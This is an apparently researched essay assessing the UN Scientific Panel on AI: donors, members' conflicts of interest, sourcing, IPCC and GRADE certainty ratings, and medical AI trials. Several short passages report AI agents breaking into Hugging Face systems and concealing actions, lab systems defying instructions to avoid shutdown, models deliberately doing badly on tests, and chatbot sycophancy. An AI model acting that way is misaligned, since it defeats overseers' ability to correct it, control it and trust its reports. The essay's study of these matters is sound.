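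UNESCO and the ITU helped review the candidates, have staff in the panel's secretariat, and together supplied five of the nine rapporteurs. The WHO and the ILO, which have spent decades judging evidence about medicines and working conditions, appear at none of these stages. If their staff had been among the rapporteurs taking notes, they could at least have pointed out when a discussion left out something that people in their field take for granted.

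Governments were unwilling to leave the panel's support to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, but that office now coordinates the secretariat. The UN says the secretariat handles logistics and provides "substantive support" when the panel asks for it, but does not direct the scientific work.

### The donors

The resolution gave the panel no budget of its own. It asked the Secretary-General to support the panel from existing resources and encouraged voluntary contributions from governments, foundations and the private sector, provided these were made public. The preliminary report says the panel could not have done its work without the support of the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic group.

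The panel's preliminary report does not say how much its funders gave. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that it also leaves out any conditions on the funding and the split between money and help in kind. They point out that a panel worried about the concentration of AI in rich countries and companies depends on three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth, though they add that this is "not evidence of capture". They propose pooling the money so that nobody can match one government's contribution to one piece of work.

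Omidyar Network has also invested in Anthropic, one of the companies whose products the panel has to assess. In April 2024 Omidyar Network (2024) announced that it had bought Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, describing the purchase as support for safe and responsible AI. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* reported that the network bought $1.5 million of the $884 million in shares sold. A stake that small gives the network almost no influence over Anthropic, but it creates a conflict of interest if the network has kept the shares, because a donor to the panel then gains if Anthropic does well. Anthropic has since been planning a stock market listing, according to ImpactAlpha's *Impact investors seek to assert human agency over the future of AI*.

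The issue reached the press in September, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close links to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". The panel could easily have published the amounts in July, and readers could then have judged for themselves how much the donations mattered.

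### Members with something at stake

Most members work at universities. The table counts each member once, under the first employer listed in their biography, except for Andrei Neznamov. His biography starts with a research institute, but he is also a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops its own language models.

| Main employer | Members |
|---|---|
| University | 26 |
| Company | 7 |
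| Public research body or national AI programme | 3 |
| Health non-profit | 1 |
| News organisation | 1 |
| None named | 2 |

Four of the seven company members work for large American technology firms: Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. The other three are a co-founder of the Spanish company Multiverse Computing, the chief executive of CoastGIS, and Neznamov. At least three of the academics have also founded companies. The resolution allows at most two members from any one company but sets no limit for the industry as a whole.

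The panel's first thematic brief assessed how AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, while Google and Meta compete with it, so several members' employers had an interest in the findings. The findings were still harsh. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN's announcement of the brief, includes the panel's warning that current training methods can lead agents to conceal their actions. This is some evidence that the company members are not softening the findings, though criticism of OpenAI is little guide to how the panel would handle a failure at Google or Meta.

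Some members also have ties to governments. Neznamov chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics, and Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under the cabinet of Japan, which is one of the donors. When the Assembly appointed the members, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

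Scientists on the panel also assess their own research. At least five of the 386 entries in the preliminary report's reference list have a panel member as an author. This is normal in scientific assessment, because people who know a subject well enough to review it have usually published on it. The usual safeguard is a second expert with no stake in the paper, but the panel's narrow mix of disciplines can leave it without one. For example, one of the five is a preprint about an AI system that helps clinicians in primary care, and its first author, Mateen, is the panel's only physician.

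Yoshua Bengio's position is more unusual because he has a leading role in both the UN Panel and the Safety Report, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it would be without this overlap. Tucker and colleagues ask why the preliminary report gives so much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and observe that these subjects match the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members. They object that the panel never explained how it chose its topics, so readers cannot tell whether the emphasis reflects a considered priority or members' personal interests. Tucker and colleagues do not doubt those members' integrity.

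Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the panel's definition of AI is biased because it obscures the people who design AI systems more than the OECD and EU definitions do. If he is right, the wording may have seemed natural to a panel made up mostly of computer scientists. But in the report containing that definition, the panel also attributes harm primarily to "design and deployment decisions", as Salvaggio acknowledges, and warns that a few firms hold too much of the technology. Both statements make it unlikely that the panel was protecting developers.

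### Safeguards, and the case for keeping industry in

Members serve in a personal capacity and have the legal status of UN "experts on mission", which the UN gives to people who work for it without joining its staff. Each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from a government or anyone else. This addresses the crudest kind of influence, but a researcher at Meta does not need instructions to know which findings would hurt the company.

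Disclosure is meant to cover the remaining conflicts of interest. A June draft resolution (UN, 2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts, including potential and perceived ones. The final text requires disclosure at nomination and throughout the term, but no longer mentions potential or perceived conflicts. It states that donations should be public but does not state this for members' declarations, and the preliminary report includes no declarations.

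According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency puts each expert's conflict-of-interest form in a searchable database, the WHO discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps the forms confidential but has a standing committee to review them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN Panel to publish all disclosures and to set up a committee that can make members step aside. The panel has no plenary of governments to write its rules, so its co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write rules that will apply to themselves. Notes at the end of their article disclose that Dignum sat on the UN body that recommended the panel, and that the site publishing the article has received money from Omidyar Network.

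Excluding company employees would remove many conflicts of interest, but the panel would lose people who know how developers train and test AI models, often before those methods are published. Many of the academics would still not be fully independent, because industry funds so much AI research. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise. An advisory council of large developers, smaller firms and businesses that use AI would tell the experts about new risks and trends, and a second council would represent civil society. Each working group could also include up to three specialists with industry ties. Company researchers could then explain how a model works without having the final say on the report's conclusions about it.

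That looks better than the present arrangement, in which company employees are full members and the public cannot see their declarations. It would also bring in knowledge that the seven company employees on the panel may not have. None of them works at OpenAI or Anthropic, so the panel already has to ask outsiders for inside knowledge of the company in its first thematic brief.

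## What counts as evidence and how certainty is stated

The companies that build the newest AI models know more about them than anyone else and decide what to publish. An assessment body has to choose which of their claims to accept alongside academic research. It also has to tell governments how certain each finding is, because otherwise a claim from a press release looks as reliable as the result of a large trial.

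### The available material

Peer-reviewed papers are a good starting point because other specialists have checked them, but the checking takes months, and by the end companies have often replaced the models in the study. The UN Panel faced this problem with a test of AI agents on research engineering tasks. In the published results, the agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours, and their success rates fell on eight-hour tasks. Models had improved since then, so the panel told readers of its preliminary report to treat the results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

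Many AI researchers avoid the wait by posting a preprint, a paper that no journal or conference has yet reviewed. At least 40 of the 386 references in the preliminary report give a preprint server as the only place of publication. The panel twice reports that attackers could trick widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts, and both times it cites only the same preprint.

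Companies publish technical reports, including system cards, which describe a new model and its results on the company's own tests. Some of their claims are easy to check. When Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, its maintainers could check whether the flaw was real. A claim that a model passed a safety test is much harder to verify, because outsiders may have neither the test nor full access to the model.

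Independent evaluators fill part of this gap. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures how long a human expert would need to do the software tasks that AI agents can complete. The panel cites METR's finding that this time has been doubling every four to seven months. Evaluators still depend on developers for access, especially for methods that require looking inside a closed model.

Companies also hold records of what people use AI for, but release only selected figures. The panel's source for how fast people have adopted AI is a statement that OpenAI issued with a $110 billion funding round, when it had a strong incentive to emphasise growth. The panel notes that no company publishes a figure covering all competing services.

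Tucker and colleagues object that the panel warns about developers assessing themselves but bases its own claims about AI's abilities on evidence from developers and groups close to them. This is only partly fair. Neither METR nor Epoch AI, the research group that compiled most of the panel's benchmark scores, builds the models it tests. The panel also explains that a test can mislead if a model has memorised the answers, or if it recognises that it is being tested and deliberately does badly. But the panel does not say which of the scores it cites are most open to these problems.

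### Which sources each body accepts

Pouget and colleagues describe the IPCC as relying on peer-reviewed literature, which is mostly right. Its procedures give that literature priority but also allow reports from governments, companies and research institutes. An author who uses such a report has to judge its quality and make a copy available to reviewers. The procedures rule out blogs, social media and personal communications, and generally newspapers and magazines.

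The IPCC learned the importance of these checks from a mistake in its 2007 assessment, which called the likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 "very high". The authors had taken the date from a report by the conservation group WWF, which had relied on an article in a popular science magazine. The IPCC withdrew the claim in January 2010, and an outside review that year found that authors had not always followed the existing rules on unreviewed sources. The claim had passed several rounds of review by experts and governments, so a rule on sources is of little use unless someone checks them.

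The Safety Report has looser rules. Bommasani (2025), who helped write the interim edition, explains in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that the report does not require peer review and that its expert authors choose evidence for its originality, impact and openness about methods, limitations and opposing views. Impact is a doubtful guide to quality, since a startling result attracts attention whether or not it is correct. But requiring peer review would exclude much of the best work, because AI researchers often publish important results without waiting for it.

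Pouget and colleagues say that the interim edition had no way to take in proprietary data. The UK government says that for the 2025 edition, the secretariat collected comments from civil society and industry leaders, and that the chair and writers decided what to do with them. Such comments can catch errors in a draft, but a company that knows a cited result is wrong may have no incentive to say so.

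The UN Panel has published no rules on sources in its preliminary report. Its reference list includcompany blogs, news stories and trade magazines alongside articles in *Nature* and *The Lancet*. The report says "AI developers are reportedly using AI to generate 75% of their new code". The only source is a blog post by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about his own company. The post is evidence only about Google, though the figure may well hold for other developers too.

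### How the IPCC states certainty

Since 2010 all IPCC working groups have used the same guidance, under which authors record up to two separate judgements about a finding. The first is their confidence in it. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate agreement as low, medium or high. They then use both ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. There is no formula, but confidence rises with stronger evidence and greater agreement, and a single weak study gives little confidence even if nobody disputes it.

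The second judgement is how probable something is. The IPCC gives each of its likelihood terms a fixed range:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
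| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Confidence and likelihood are easy to confuse. A fair die has about a 17% chance of landing on six, which is "unlikely" on this scale, and anyone can say so with very high confidence. Authors normally give a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high. If the evidence is overwhelming, they may state a finding as fact.

Fixed terms let readers follow a finding from one assessment to the next. In 2001 the IPCC judged it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. In 2007 this became "very likely", and in 2013 the IPCC called it "extremely likely" that human influence was the dominant cause. By 2021 it was calling human influence on warming "unequivocal". Delegates fought over the word "very" in 2007 because removing it would have lowered the stated minimum probability from 90% to 66%.

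An AI panel could use the confidence scale straight away, but it would rarely be able to use the likelihood scale for the gravest risks. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a meltdown by breaking it down into failures of known parts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that this works poorly for AI because nobody can list in advance all the ways a general-purpose system might fail. The paper finds few methods for putting probabilities on catastrophic scenarios, and says researchers usually describe them in narratives that leave the uncertainty implicit. Under the IPCC's rules, most findings about these scenarios would get a confidence level and no percentage, which is less than a minister might want but better than a made-up number.

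### How readers misunderstand the words

A defined scale works only if readers use the definitions, and most do not. Budescu, Broomell and Por tested this in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009) by asking 223 volunteers what probability each of 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 assessment conveyed. One group saw only the sentences, and a second could also look up the IPCC's table of definitions. The other two groups saw a numerical range next to the probability term in every sentence, and one of these groups saw narrower ranges than the IPCC's.

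The volunteers tended to read the terms as less extreme than the IPCC intends, taking "very likely" to mean less than 90% and "very unlikely" to mean more than 10%. Giving them the table did little to help. They came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence itself included the numbers.

In 2014 Budescu and different colleagues repeated the comparison with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Across the samples, people again read the statements as closer to 50% than intended, and adding numerical ranges reduced the error. The ranges also made interpretations in different languages more alike. This matters for the UN Panel because the United Nations published the executive summary of the Panel's preliminary report in six languages.

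These were mostly members of the public, and officials who work with IPCC reports every day may do better. Some of the gap may reflect disbelief. In a 2012 study of American adults, Budescu and colleagues found that interpretations varied with ideology and views on climate change, but that adding the numbers helped regardless of those views. An AI panel has no old reports to stay consistent with, so it could write "likely (66–100%)" from the start.

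### Two findings from the preliminary report

The UN Panel uses none of this. It hedges with ordinary words such as "may" and "reportedly", and lists seven subjects near the end on which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". That list is useful, but all the findings outside it appear equally solid, although the evidence for them varies enormously.

One of the best-supported sentences is "AI performance on leading performance benchmarks has risen sharply in recent years". The panel gives scores from three difficult tests. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, the best models went from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant to be hard for AI, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On the mathematics test FrontierMath it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. In the IPCC's style, the sentence might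 read:

> Scores on leading AI benchmarks have risen sharply since 2023 (robust evidence, high agreement; very high confidence).

Governments mainly want to know whether AI has become better at the work these tests imitate. That claim needs its own rating, and "high confidence" would be reasonable. Some answers may have leaked into the training data, but leaks would have to be widespread to explain improvement on so many tests at once, including METR's measure of task length. The size of the improvement in real work would deserve a lower rating.

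The panel has much weaker evidence for its claim about an AI health assistant in "a national digital health application", which it does not name. It says the assistant had 93% diagnostic accuracy in the first assessment of patients, against 85% for "a comparable foreign solution". Its only source is an article in a trade magazine, *Scientific Computing World*. The article's web address identifies the product as a Sber health assistant built on GigaChat, the language model of the Russian bank Sberbank. One of the panel's members is a managing director at Sberbank. Nothing suggests that he wrote the passage, but readers should have been able to see the connection without studying the reference list.

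The sentence also lacks most of what a doctor would ask about. The panel does not state how many cases the test included, who ran it or which foreign product came second. It gives diagnostic accuracy as a result for triage, although naming an illness and deciding how urgently a patient needs care are different tasks. And it offers the result as an example of why health programmes should suit local conditions, which a comparison of two different products cannot establish. A more careful version would be:

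> In a test reported by a trade magazine, a Russian AI health assistant reached 93% diagnostic accuracy, against 85% for a foreign product (limited evidence; low confidence).

Low confidence does not mean that the figure is wrong. But under the IPCC's guidance, authors should include low-confidence findings only on matters of major concern, and should explain why they included them. They would probably have cut this one. Applying GRADE, a system for rating evidence in health research, would raise similar doubts.

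Ratings could also make qualifications harder to drop from the summary. In the body of the report, the panel says that automated laboratories achieved more than tenfold "higher data throughput" in materials research. The executive summary describes this as a tenfold increase in "the speed of materials discovery", but a laboratory can produce ten times as much data without finding new materials ten times as fast.

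### Recording disagreement

The panel describes its preliminary report as a "broad consensus" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous". Readers cannot tell from this wording which findings some members reject, or how many members object.

Tucker and colleagues call the result a "smoothed" consensus. This is too harsh about the published research, because the panel does describe several disagreements there. For example, it sets American evidence of falling employment among young workers beside Danish evidence of almost no effect, and it gives economic forecasts that differ by a factor of ten. But the criticism is right about disagreements among the panel's own members, which do not appear anywhere. It would be surprising if 40 experts agreed about the risk of losing control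 of AI. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to define what it counts as consensus and to present competing views with the grounds for each.

The UK government's interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) has a one-page section for dissent, called "Differing views", after the conclusion. Ireland's complaint about an "excessively negative" tone belongs in that kind of section. Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, who was Ireland's member of the advisory panel, later told Silicon Republic in *‘The stakes are high’* (2025) that he had worked as a conduit for the country's AI experts, so the objection may have reflected more than his own opinion.

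Publishing the dissent was a good decision, particularly for a report whose chair had the final say. But the dissent objected that the tone of the whole document was too negative, so policymakers cannot learn from it which risk the dissenter considers exaggerated, or why. A dissent attached to a particular finding, with a reason, would be much more useful. The IPCC's footnotes are at least attached to a sentence, although they record the objections of governments, not scientists.

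Writing before the UN Panel existed, Bommasani argued that reviewing the evidence and forming a consensus are separate jobs, and that nobody in AI was doing the second. He proposed leaving evidence reviews to the Safety Report and giving the job of forming a consensus to NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. He suggested three trial projects: a working group that meets throughout the year, a special track for papers that compare conflicting evidence or survey scientists' views, and public debates with participants surveyed before and after.

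He suggests starting with two technical questions that already hinder policy: which tests of a model count as the "state of the art", a phrase the EU's AI Act uses without defining, and which models a law should cover. An executive order under President Biden used a threshold based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Some researchers defend such thresholds, others consider them a poor guide to risk, and still others would use them only alongside other measures.

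Bommasani notes that NeurIPS already publishes work on policy and has often widened its scope, in answer to the many researchers who would say a scientific conference should stay out of policy. Researchers would also object that the field is too divided, but people who disagree about the danger of AI can still agree on how to measure it, and Bommasani points out that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely before the IPCC brought them together.

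The two technical questions suit NeurIPS well, and a survey would show how many experts hold each view, which the UN Panel's "broad consensus" does not. But a survey measures only agreement, and most of those voting on a question may never have studied it. AI researchers at a conference would also be poor judges of AI's effects on wages or hospitals. NeurIPS depends heavily on industry for its attendance, leadership and money. Bommasani acknowledges this but believes NeurIPS can manage it.

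Geden (2025) describes the IPCC's consensus as both scientifically authoritative and politically legitimised. Even a well-run conference such as NeurIPS could supply only the scientific authority. Bommasani himself warns that seeking consensus, even among scientists alone, tends to favour expected outcomes that experts can quantify and to play down extreme ones.

### Does the panel's definition hide the developers?

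Wording can favour one side of a dispute even in a sentence that no expert would call false. Salvaggio makes this argument about the UN Panel's definition of AI, which he compares with earlier official ones. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives" and is "designed to operate" with some autonomy. It dropped both phrases in 2023. The EU's AI Act brought back "designed" in 2024. The Panel's definition uses neither phrase and describes systems that "perceive, learn and act".

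Salvaggio calls the result "the system from nowhere". He argues that if AI seems to act by itself, governments will ask what it might do next and forget to ask who built it that way. He is right about the definition, which mentions no developer or purpose, and about some later passages. For instance, the panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", or flattery, to prolong conversations. Salvaggio objects that companies trained the models in a way that encouraged flattery, and then released them.

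The report does discuss the people responsible, contrary to his broader claim that they are effectively absent from it. In the same list as the sentence on sycophancy, the panel writes that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable" and depends on choices in development and deployment. Elsewhere it cites Stanford University's AI Index finding that 91% of notable models in 2025 came from private companies, and says decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". The panel also spends most of a page on the limits of benchmarks, though he accuses it of relying on benchmarks without acknowledging those limits.

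His criticism about the workers who label data and moderate content is better supported. The panel mentions human-labelled data as a bottleneck and lists annotation as one step in a supply chain that needs more study, but it does not discuss these workers' pay or conditions.

Some of Salvaggio's wording goes too far in the other direction. He writes that the panel "mistakes engineered behavior for emergent behavior", as if developers must have intended whatever a model does. Training can produce behaviour that nobody wanted or foresaw, and the companies are still responsible for the training. The panel could convey both the responsibility and the unintended result by writing that companies train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and the chatbots learn to flatter. This is as neutral as the panel's version and more informative,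 because it shows a regulator where to intervene.

The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, wants the panel to make the ownership and business model of large technology companies its central finding. The panel's figures support a strong statement about the industry's concentration. But whether concentration matters more than cyberattacks or child abuse images is a judgement about priorities, which a confidence rating can't settle.

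## Health: from clinical trials to rules for AI

Doctors and health officials have spent decades working out how much weight a study deserves and who should act on it. A finding goes through several steps to get from a clinical trial to a rule, and different people are in charge of each. These steps work fairly well for AI tools that do one medical job, but much less well for chatbots that people consult about their health.

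### From a trial to a rule

Evidence for a treatment usually starts with a randomised trial, in which researchers choose at random which patients get it. Reviewers then gather all the trials on the same question in a systematic review. They set out their search method in advance so that they cannot pick the results they like. They rate how trustworthy the combined evidence is, often with the GRADE system, and a guideline panel uses the rating to recommend what doctors should do. A regulator decides whether a company may sell the product and for what purpose. For a new drug, this decision usually comes before the guideline. After release, the company and the regulator collect reports of harm, and the regulator can restrict or withdraw the product.

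The steroid dexamethasone went through most of these steps in three months in 2020. In June, researchers on the British RECOVERY trial announced that the drug reduced deaths from severe COVID-19. Among patients on ventilators, 29% of those who got it died within 28 days, compared with 41% of those who did not. By early September, a WHO-coordinated group had pooled the results of seven steroid trials. The WHO then recommended steroids for severe cases and advised against them for mild ones. Later that month, the European Medicines Agency endorsed dexamethasone for patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator.

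An assessment body would do only the middle part of this work, the review and the rating. The UN Panel's preliminary report included a review but no rating.

### How GRADE works

Users of GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) begin by fixing the question, which Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues (2025) divide into a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. For breast screening, the question could be whether AI-supported reading, compared with reading by two radiologists, changes the number of cancers that screening misses among women who attend, since "Does AI help?" is too vague to rate.

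Reviewers then rate their certainty about each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. In the simplified version that *Core GRADE 4* (2025) helps to set out, evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from other studies of treatments starts at low. Reviewers can lower the rating for five reasons, by one or two levels each, and can raise it for three. The same eight reasons appear in *Impact of HPV vaccine on CIN2+ recurrence after conization*, a review of whether vaccination helps women after surgery for precancerous changes in the cervix. They would apply to medical AI roughly as follows:

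| Reason | Effect on rating | Example in medical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Lowers | The developer runs the test and marks the answers |
| Inconsistency | Lowers | A tool helps in one trial and makes no difference in the next |
| Indirectness | Lowers | Researchers test a tool for patients on textbook cases |
| Imprecision | Lowers | The study is too small to tell a benefit from chance |
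| Publication bias | Lowers | Companies publish only the small studies that went well |
| Large effect | Raises | The number of missed cancers falls by half or more |
| Dose–response | Raises | Clinics that use the tool more see larger gains |
| Confounding that would hide the effect | Raises | Clinics with the tool have sicker patients and still do better |

The reasons for raising a rating matter because researchers cannot test everything in a randomised trial. Nobody could assign people at random to smoke for 30 years, but the effect of smoking on lung cancer is so large, and rises so clearly with the number of cigarettes smoked, that few people doubt it. Much of what governments want to know about AI will also have to come from studies without random assignment.

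The IPCC's confidence scale has no fixed starting point, so two author teams can reach different levels from the same studies, and readers may be unable to see why. GRADE also involves judgement, but its users have to state each reason for raising or lowering a rating. They also keep the rating separate from the recommendation. A guideline panel with high-certainty evidence may still decide against a treatment because the benefit is small, the cost is high or patients dislike it. An assessment meant to be policy-relevant but not prescriptive could rate evidence this way and leave recommendations to others.

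### Hazard and risk

Health agencies also distinguish hazard from risk, which people often confuse when they discuss AI. A hazard is something that can cause harm, while risk is how likely and how large the harm is at a given exposure.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the WHO, identifies hazards. Its experts judge how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer, and class it as carcinogenic, probably carcinogenic, possibly carcinogenic or not classifiable. The classes do not show how dangerous something is. Tobacco smoke and processed meat are both in the top class because the evidence is convincing for both, although smoking causes far more cancer.

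In July 2023 IARC classed aspartame, a sweetener in many diet drinks, as "possibly carcinogenic", based on limited evidence of a link with liver cancer in people and limited evidence from animals. On the same day a second expert committee, run by the WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, published its own evaluation. That committee considers how much of an additive people can safely consume, and it left the acceptable daily intake of aspartame at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A 70-kilogram adult would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans of diet drink a day to exceed that, depending on how much aspartame each can contains.

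The two committees' findings were compatible, because one had asked whether aspartame could cause cancer and the other how much of it was safe. But IARC's decision had leaked two weeks earlier, while the food committee was still meeting, so the first headlines covered only IARC's finding.

Much of the evidence on AI resembles IARC's half. The UN Panel reports that AI systems in laboratory settings have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. This shows that they can do so. How often it would happen outside the laboratory, and how much damage it would do, depends on which systems companies release, what those systems can access and how closely people monitor them. The panel doesn't estimate the frequency or the damage, and probably nobody could yet.

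The panel's wording does not always separate the two questions. The panel warns that advanced abilities "may allow novice private actors to use AI in malicious ways". That "may" could mean that the evidence is weak, or that it is strong but few novices would succeed. A government would respond differently to each. IARC's "possibly" is also easy to misread as a probability, but IARC at least publishes a definition.

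The comparison with aspartame is limited because the sweetener in a diet drink, unlike AI, stays much the same from year to year, and the food committee had the dose data it needed to set a limit. A single event might be enough to cause the worst outcomes people fear from AI, and nobody has a measure of exposure. A panel should therefore publish hazards even when it cannot estimate the risk, as long as it states that the estimate is missing.

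The distinction between a model's ability and its effect matters for benefits too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes a randomised trial in which GPT-4 scored 92% on written cases when it worked alone. Doctors who could consult it scored 76%, and doctors who could not scored 74%, a two-point difference that could be due to chance.

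### Breast screening in Sweden

Some of the strongest evidence for medical AI comes from the MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas.

The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to mammography screening with or without AI. Sánchez reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Finding more cancers is not always good, because some would never have harmed the woman. The main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which appear between screenings after a clear result. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers,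 Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading would lead to at most 20% more interval cancers than reading without AI. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that interval is just below the limit of 1.20, so AI-supported reading passed. The interval also includes 1, meaning no difference, so the trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's own announcement, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, nevertheless has "Fewer missed cancer cases" in its title. That claim is easier to defend for sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. The share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5% in both groups.

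Nobody yet knows whether fewer women will die. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of harmless cancers) or deaths from breast cancer. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel argues that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. That is plausible, but small early cancers are also the most likely to be overdiagnosed.

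The UN Panel cites this trial in a sentence about AI "delivering early disease screening" and other services "in resource-limited settings". But the trial took place in Sweden, which has enough radiologists to read every mammogram twice. Diagnostic tools can fail in new settings, so the trial is weak evidence for a claim about poor countries.

### Primary care in Kenya

The evidence from Kenya is closer to what the UN Panel needed. Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built AI Consult, a tool that runs on an OpenAI language model. It checks what a clinician types into a patient's record and comments automatically when it detects a problem.

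The first results came from *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), which studied 39,849 visits and found that clinicians with the AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. All the study's authors worked at Penda, OpenAI or the county government. Errors are also an indirect measure of patients' health, since a patient may recover despite an error or stay ill without one.

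In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, health workers with a three-year diploma, to work with or without a generative AI decision support tool. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others.

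These percentages, which make the tool look slightly harmful, don't account for the uneven split of patients within clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw clinicians with the tool and 401 saw clinicians without it, while at another, more patients saw clinicians without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval included no effect. They estimate that the tool led to between 13 fewer failures and one more failure per 1,000 patients, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible.

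The tool did improve the clinicians' notes and treatment plans, according to the experts who reviewed them. Those experts also checked 1,000 of its most serious alerts and judged 92% of the advice safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of these cases, and the experts considered 72% of the decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. An earlier study, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), found that clinicians took up helpful and harmful suggestions unevenly. In both studies, the model's effect depended on how clinicians used its advice as well as on what the model could do.

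The UN Panel wrote that studies in Kenya "demonstrated improved outcomes" from AI support of this kind. It cited a preprint by several of the same researchers about what clinicians learn from the tool. The claim is defensible if "outcomes" includes the quality of notes, but most ministers would take the word to mean healthier patients. In the randomised trial, the main outcome did not significantly improve. The panel could have added a sentence reporting this, because the journal accepted the trial paper on 2 June 2026, four weeks before the panel published its report, and the paper's last-named author was Bilal Mateen, the panel's only physician.

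In their systematic review, *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, Naye, Ouellet and colleagues (2026) found that the tools clinics had put into use had limited and inconsistent effects. They also found that researchers had judged safety mostly from self-reported side effects and technical faults, with no structured monitoring for risks specific to AI.

### Do doctors lose their skill?

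Doctors who rely on AI may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from a Polish study of 19 doctors who perform colonoscopies, which Zhou (2025) reviewed for the American College of Gastroenterology in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy: Could It Be Making Us Worse?* Before AI came into routine use, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, when they worked without AI, the rate was 22.4%.

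That fall is worrying, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison, so the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed in between. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which 13 doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial covered 5,013 colonoscopies and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For inexperienced doctors, the rate was 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. For experienced doctors, it stayed between about 27% and 28% throughout.

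The Norwegian result is reassuring but not conclusive. The study also lacked random assignment, and three of its seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The two studies measured slightly different things. Under GRADE, the evidence for lost skill would start at low certainty and probably drop to very low because the studies' results are inconsistent. An assessment could fairly report that doctors might lose skill and that hospitals should check, but it could not give the Polish figure as the expected effect.

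### Rating the 93% claim

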